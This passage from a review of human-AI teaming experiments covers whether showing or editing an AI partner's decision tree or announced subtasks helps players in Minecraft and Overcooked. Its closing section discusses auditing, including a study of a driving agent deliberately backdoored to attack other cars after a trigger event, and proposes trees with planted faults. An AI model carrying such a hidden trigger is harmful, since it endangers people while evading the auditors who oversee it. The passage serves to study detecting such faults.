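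When Paleja and colleagues looked at the data, they noticed that the times for building alone fell into two clusters. They called the 17 faster builders "experts" and the 13 slower ones "novices", and analysed the groups separately:

- Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with no explanation. The full trees did not help them, and they were significantly slower with the trees than with the messages.
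- Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without. Those who got explanations of both trees were also slower than those who got only one.

The researchers suggest that experts already had a good idea of what a cooperative partner would do, so reading about it took time and taught them little. Novices had more to learn, but could absorb only a short phrase while playing. The explanation is sensible, though the study did not test it directly.

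The results need confirmation because the researchers decided to split the participants after seeing the data. They had timed participants building alone before the team games, so the AI could not have affected who counted as an expert. But 30 people can be divided in many ways, and some will produce significant differences by chance. The slowdown among experts was also only just significant (t(33) = 2.09, p ≈ 0.044). The "novices" were the slower participants, not people new to the game.

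Participants rated the AI with visible trees as a better teammate, closer to them and more intelligent than the same AI without an explanation. Experts and novices gave similar ratings, so the experts apparently liked the explanations even though these slowed their building. Because the program was identical in both cases, the explanation alone must have changed how people saw it, whereas in Hanabi people preferred one partner to another because the two behaved differently.

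Among participants who got explanations of only one tree, trust was also higher with the tree than with no explanation. The extra trust may have been justified, since the researchers had tuned the AI to cooperate well. But participants never faced a situation where the AI would fail, so the study can't show whether reading the tree would have made them appropriately cautious.

### The same tree, shown or hidden

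The 2024 experiment by Paleja and colleagues used the two kitchens and the small learned trees described earlier. The 50 participants were aged 18 to 32, and most were engineering students. The researchers randomly assigned ten of them to each of five groups. Everyone played four rounds in Forced Coordination and four in Optional Collaboration, and tried to get the highest score they could in the last round of each. The groups differed in their partner and in what happened between rounds:

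| Group | Partner | Between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Editing | Tree | The person can change the tree and sees the result |
| Retraining | Tree | The AI adjusts its tree to the person, who then sees it |
| Shown | Tree | The person sees the tree, which never changes |
| Hidden | Same tree as the "shown" group | The person sees only a page announcing a pause |
| Network | Neural network trained by Fictitious Co-Play | The person sees only a page announcing a pause |

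In the retraining group, the AI used the latest rounds to update a behaviour-cloned model of the person, then trained with that model for five minutes. It kept its old tree if the new one did worse.

The "shown" and "hidden" groups give the cleanest comparison, because the AI followed the same policy in both and the groups differed only in whether people could see it. Paleja and colleagues compared each person's best score in each kitchen and found no measurable benefit from seeing the tree. Distraction might explain the Minecraft result, but it can't easily explain this one, because people looked at the tree between rounds and not while they were cooking.

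One possible reason is that there was little to learn from seeing the tree. It had two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, so people in the "hidden" group may have worked out most of its behaviour after a round or two. People would have more to learn from seeing a larger tree, but it would also be harder to read.

The comparison also had only ten people in each group, so a standard test would reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 1.3 standard deviations or more. The researchers could have missed a moderate benefit or harm from seeing the tree.

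People did better with the network than with the trees. In Forced Coordination, their best scores were significantly higher than those of all four tree groups. In Optional Collaboration, they were significantly higher than those of the retraining, shown and hidden groups. This is a good reason to choose that network over those trees, but it isn't evidence that a readable form makes a partner worse, because the network had also scored much higher than the tree in simulation, after training with a much more varied set of partners. The researchers acknowledge that this affects the comparison. People in the hidden group also did worse than people playing with the network, even though the tree was a black box to them too.

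### Editing the tree

People in the editing group could add or remove questions, choose different features for them, and change the actions at the leaves or their probabilities. They could expand the tree to 16 leaves and had no time limit.

In Optional Collaboration, the editing group reached significantly higher best scores than the other three tree groups, and its scores were not significantly lower than the network group's. But in the last round, which people had prepared for, Paleja and colleagues found that the editing group significantly outperformed only the group that saw the tree but could not change it.

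Editing helped less in Forced Coordination, where the network group clearly did better. Several people who edited their tree beat the network group's highest score in the third or fourth round, but the editing group as a whole did not improve significantly over the four rounds. In Optional Collaboration, the editing and retraining groups both improved.

There is a simple reason why editing might help when seeing doesn't. The team's score $S(\pi_c, \pi_p)$ depends on the AI's policy and the person's. Someone who can only read the AI's policy has to accept it and find the best way to play with it, so the highest expected score they can reach is

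$$\max_{\pi_p} S(\pi_c, \pi_p)$$

Someone who can edit the tree also chooses $\pi_c$, which can raise this maximum but can't lower it. In Optional Collaboration, for example, passing ingredients can earn more than working alone. If the AI's tree has no rule for giving or taking ingredients, a person who reads it will understand why passing doesn't work, but can't make it work without changing the tree.

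No group came close to the 408 points that two programmed cooks earned by passing ingredients, so letting people edit a policy didn't ensure that they found a good one. The editing software may have been part of the problem. Its average usability score was 58, with a standard deviation of 28. Some participants rated it above 75, which the researchers describe as good, and others below 35, which they describe as poor. People who were familiar with decision trees improved more in Optional Collaboration and scored higher in the last round. Most participants studied engineering, so nurses or factory workers might find editing harder.

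The starting tree also performed poorly in Optional Collaboration, so users had a lot of room to improve it. Editing a better tree might improve performance less, and a careless change could make the tree worse. Paleja and colleagues suggest that future software could check or simulate the edited policy before the next round.

In Optional Collaboration, the editing group also rated teamwork as more fluent than the hidden and retraining groups did, and saw the AI more positively. Ratings did not differ significantly between the shown and hidden groups, which contrasts with the higher ratings for visible trees in Minecraft. They also did not differ significantly between the editing and network groups, so people can feel as positive about a black-box partner that plays well as about a readable one they can change.

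### A partner that announces its next task

Most strong partners are networks. In *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Fernandes and Sardinha (2026) tested a way to show people part of what such a network is doing. Their agent has two levels. At every time step, a manager network chooses one of twelve subtasks, such as picking up an onion or serving soup, and a worker network chooses the moves to carry it out.

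The explanation puts the manager's current choice into words. It is accurate in that this choice directs the worker, but it doesn't include the manager's reasons, and both networks remain unreadable. The person learns less than from a decision tree, which also shows what would make the AI act differently.

In a pilot with eight graduate students, a constant stream of these messages proved overwhelming, partly because the manager often changed its mind. The researchers therefore wrote four rules for when the agent should announce its subtask, in order of priority:

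1. Blocking: the person is in the agent's way or next to its path. The agent might say "Excuse me, I want to" and name the subtask.
2. Critical path: the agent has chosen a step that is essential for finishing a soup, such as adding the last onion.
3. Distance: the agent has walked a certain number of tiles since its last message.
4. Subtask change: the manager has switched to a new subtask.

After each message, the agent stays silent for at least six seconds. In an 80-second game, this allows about 13 messages.

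The experiment had 38 participants, most of them experienced gamers. Fourteen got no explanations, 14 read them at the bottom of the screen, and 10 heard the same words from a computer voice. Each person played four games in Counter Circuit.

Players without explanations averaged 125.0 points and those with explanations averaged 114.2, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.136). The difference was 0.51 standard deviations, and the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting one of 0.86, so Fernandes and Sardinha rightly describe the work as exploratory. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 25 points lower with explanations to about 4 points higher. Explanations are therefore unlikely to raise scores much for players like these, and it is quite possible that they lower scores moderately.

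The researchers are more hopeful about the effect of explanations on learning. Scores rose by an average of 11.2 points per game with spoken explanations, 8.0 with written ones and 4.6 with none. The difference between having explanations and having none was again not significant (p = 0.087), and it might also reflect a worse start. The group with spoken explanations averaged 116.0 points. If this is an average over all four games, the trends imply that the group started about 19 points behind the group without explanations and was about level with it in the last game. The announcements may have confused people until they got used to them, or the groups may have differed by chance.

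Speech also seemed to harm people's relationship with the agent. On a seven-point scale, they rated their bond with it at 4.65 without explanations, 4.26 with text and 3.23 with speech. The rating for speech was significantly lower than the other two. Fernandes and Sardinha think that a spoken intention sounds like a promise, which the agent breaks whenever the manager picks something else. Someone in the text group also wrote that in the last two games the agent repeatedly announced one action and then took another.

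This explanation is plausible, but the finding should be replicated. Only ten people heard the voice, and its quality depended on their browser. The text group may also have been less annoyed because several of its members overlooked the messages until later games. The shorter conference version by Fernandes and Sardinha reported no significant effects on any of these questionnaires, so the result comes from a later analysis of the same experiment.

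In Paleja and colleagues' Minecraft experiment, players felt closer to an AI that displayed status messages. The AI's actions took many time steps, so its messages may have stayed accurate for longer. If so, a developer could improve the explanations by making the manager keep each choice for a few seconds. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest a similar change.

### What people saw, when and who they were

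The experiments differ in so many ways that their results don't contradict one another:

| | Minecraft, 2021 (second study) | Overcooked, 2024 | Overcooked, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner's policy | Hand-written trees | Learned trees, and a network for one group | Two learned networks |
| What people saw | Current output or whole trees | Whole tree | Current subtask |
| When they saw it | During play | Between rounds | During play |
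| Participants | 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft | 50 people, mostly engineering students | 38 people, mostly experienced gamers |
| Effect of seeing it on performance | Slower players gained from messages, faster players lost time | No measurable benefit | No significant difference |

Only slower players who read short messages clearly gained from seeing a policy. The 2026 participants were probably more like the Minecraft experts, and their lower average with explanations is consistent with this. We can't infer much about beginners from either result. We also don't know how much the timing matters, because nobody has shown the same explanation to one group during play and to another between games.

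### Why understanding may not raise the score

The most obvious reason is that reading a message takes a cook's attention away from the kitchen. One participant in the 2026 experiment was so focused on the middle of the screen that they noticed the messages only in the last game. Spoken messages avoid this problem, but the group that heard them did not score significantly higher than the group that read them.

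People can also learn a lot about a partner by working with it. In *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025), some people prepared for a fast-paced surveillance task by reading documentation about their AI teammate, including how it made decisions and where it was stronger or weaker than a person. Others practised with the AI and worked out much of the same information, although they felt they understood its internal processes less well.

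That study also found that understanding can lower the score by changing how people behave. People who had read the documentation adopted sophisticated team strategies fastest, but they avoided risks, which kept them from reaching high scores. Such caution might be desirable in a safety-critical job, but it would look like a failure in a study that measured only the score.

Another possibility is that the explanations gave people the wrong kind of information. A cook needs to know where the AI will be in a few seconds to avoid a collision or share the work, and the AI's current subtask indicates this only roughly. Fernandes and Sardinha describe an earlier experiment by Wang, Chen and Liu in Overcooked-AI, in which a separate network predicted a black-box agent's next moves and displayed them on the screen. This improved coordination, even though people still couldn't read the agent's policy.

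All of these explanations assume that people understood the policy. The 2021 researchers tested understanding in their first study and team performance in their second, with different people, because the questions would have disrupted the game. The Overcooked experiments measured scores and ratings but did not test whether people could predict what their partner would do. So nobody has yet shown that the same people understood a partner better and still failed to score higher with it. Researchers could easily check this by asking participants a few prediction questions after the last round.

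### Whether a reader would catch an unsafe policy

None of the three experiments tested whether people can spot a dangerous policy by reading it, which would matter more to an auditor than the score. The researchers meant all the partners to be helpful and did not ask participants to approve or reject one. The projection questions in Minecraft come fairly close, but they tested whether people could predict what the AI would do in other situations, not whether they would recognise its behaviour as unsafe. People in the 2024 editing group did look for faults, but only ones that lowered their score.

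Some recent studies of single agents are closer to what an auditor would need. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a driving agent deliberately built to drive normally until a certain event occurs and then try to hit other cars. Participants with some knowledge of computer science had to identify the event, using either an interactive explanation system or a fixed summary of the agent's behaviour. An auditor's task would be harder because an auditor, unlike these participants, would not know whether there was a trigger to find.

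*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) describes a randomised trial with 70 people of whether explanations help them recognise why an agent failed. Such explanations would be useful after an accident, but an auditor has to find the fault before it causes one. In *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025), a person first sees a summary of the agent's policy and can then stop the agent at any time and take over for a while. If people knew when to step in, that would be good evidence that the summary had shown them where the agent was likely to fail.

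An explanation can also be least accurate in the situations that matter most for safety. *xSRL* (2024) summarises an agent's behaviour as a graph with estimates of risk, and tested explanations of this kind with 270 people. The graph predicted 63.4% of the agent's actions in normal conditions, but 42.8% when an adversary interfered with half of them. A decision tree that controls the agent would not have this problem, although a person could still misread it.

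People may not notice when they have misunderstood a policy. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) showed 100 people explanations of agents playing Pacman and asked them to identify each agent's goal. Their confidence correlated only very weakly with their accuracy, and how well they thought they understood the explanations did not correlate with their accuracy. An inspector's belief that they understand a policy is therefore a poor reason to approve it.

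Like those in *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, participants in these studies were observers. They saw explanations of an agent, not a readable policy that controlled it. A more direct test would give people a set of decision trees for an AI cooking partner, some with a planted fault, such as a rule that makes the AI block the only passage while its partner carries soup. Participants would accept or reject each tree before anyone played with it. Another group would judge the same AI partners by watching them play for the same amount of time. Researchers would need to count false alarms as well as missed faults, because someone who rejects every tree will catch every fault. They should also include some trees in which the planted rule can never apply, since a careful reader should accept those.
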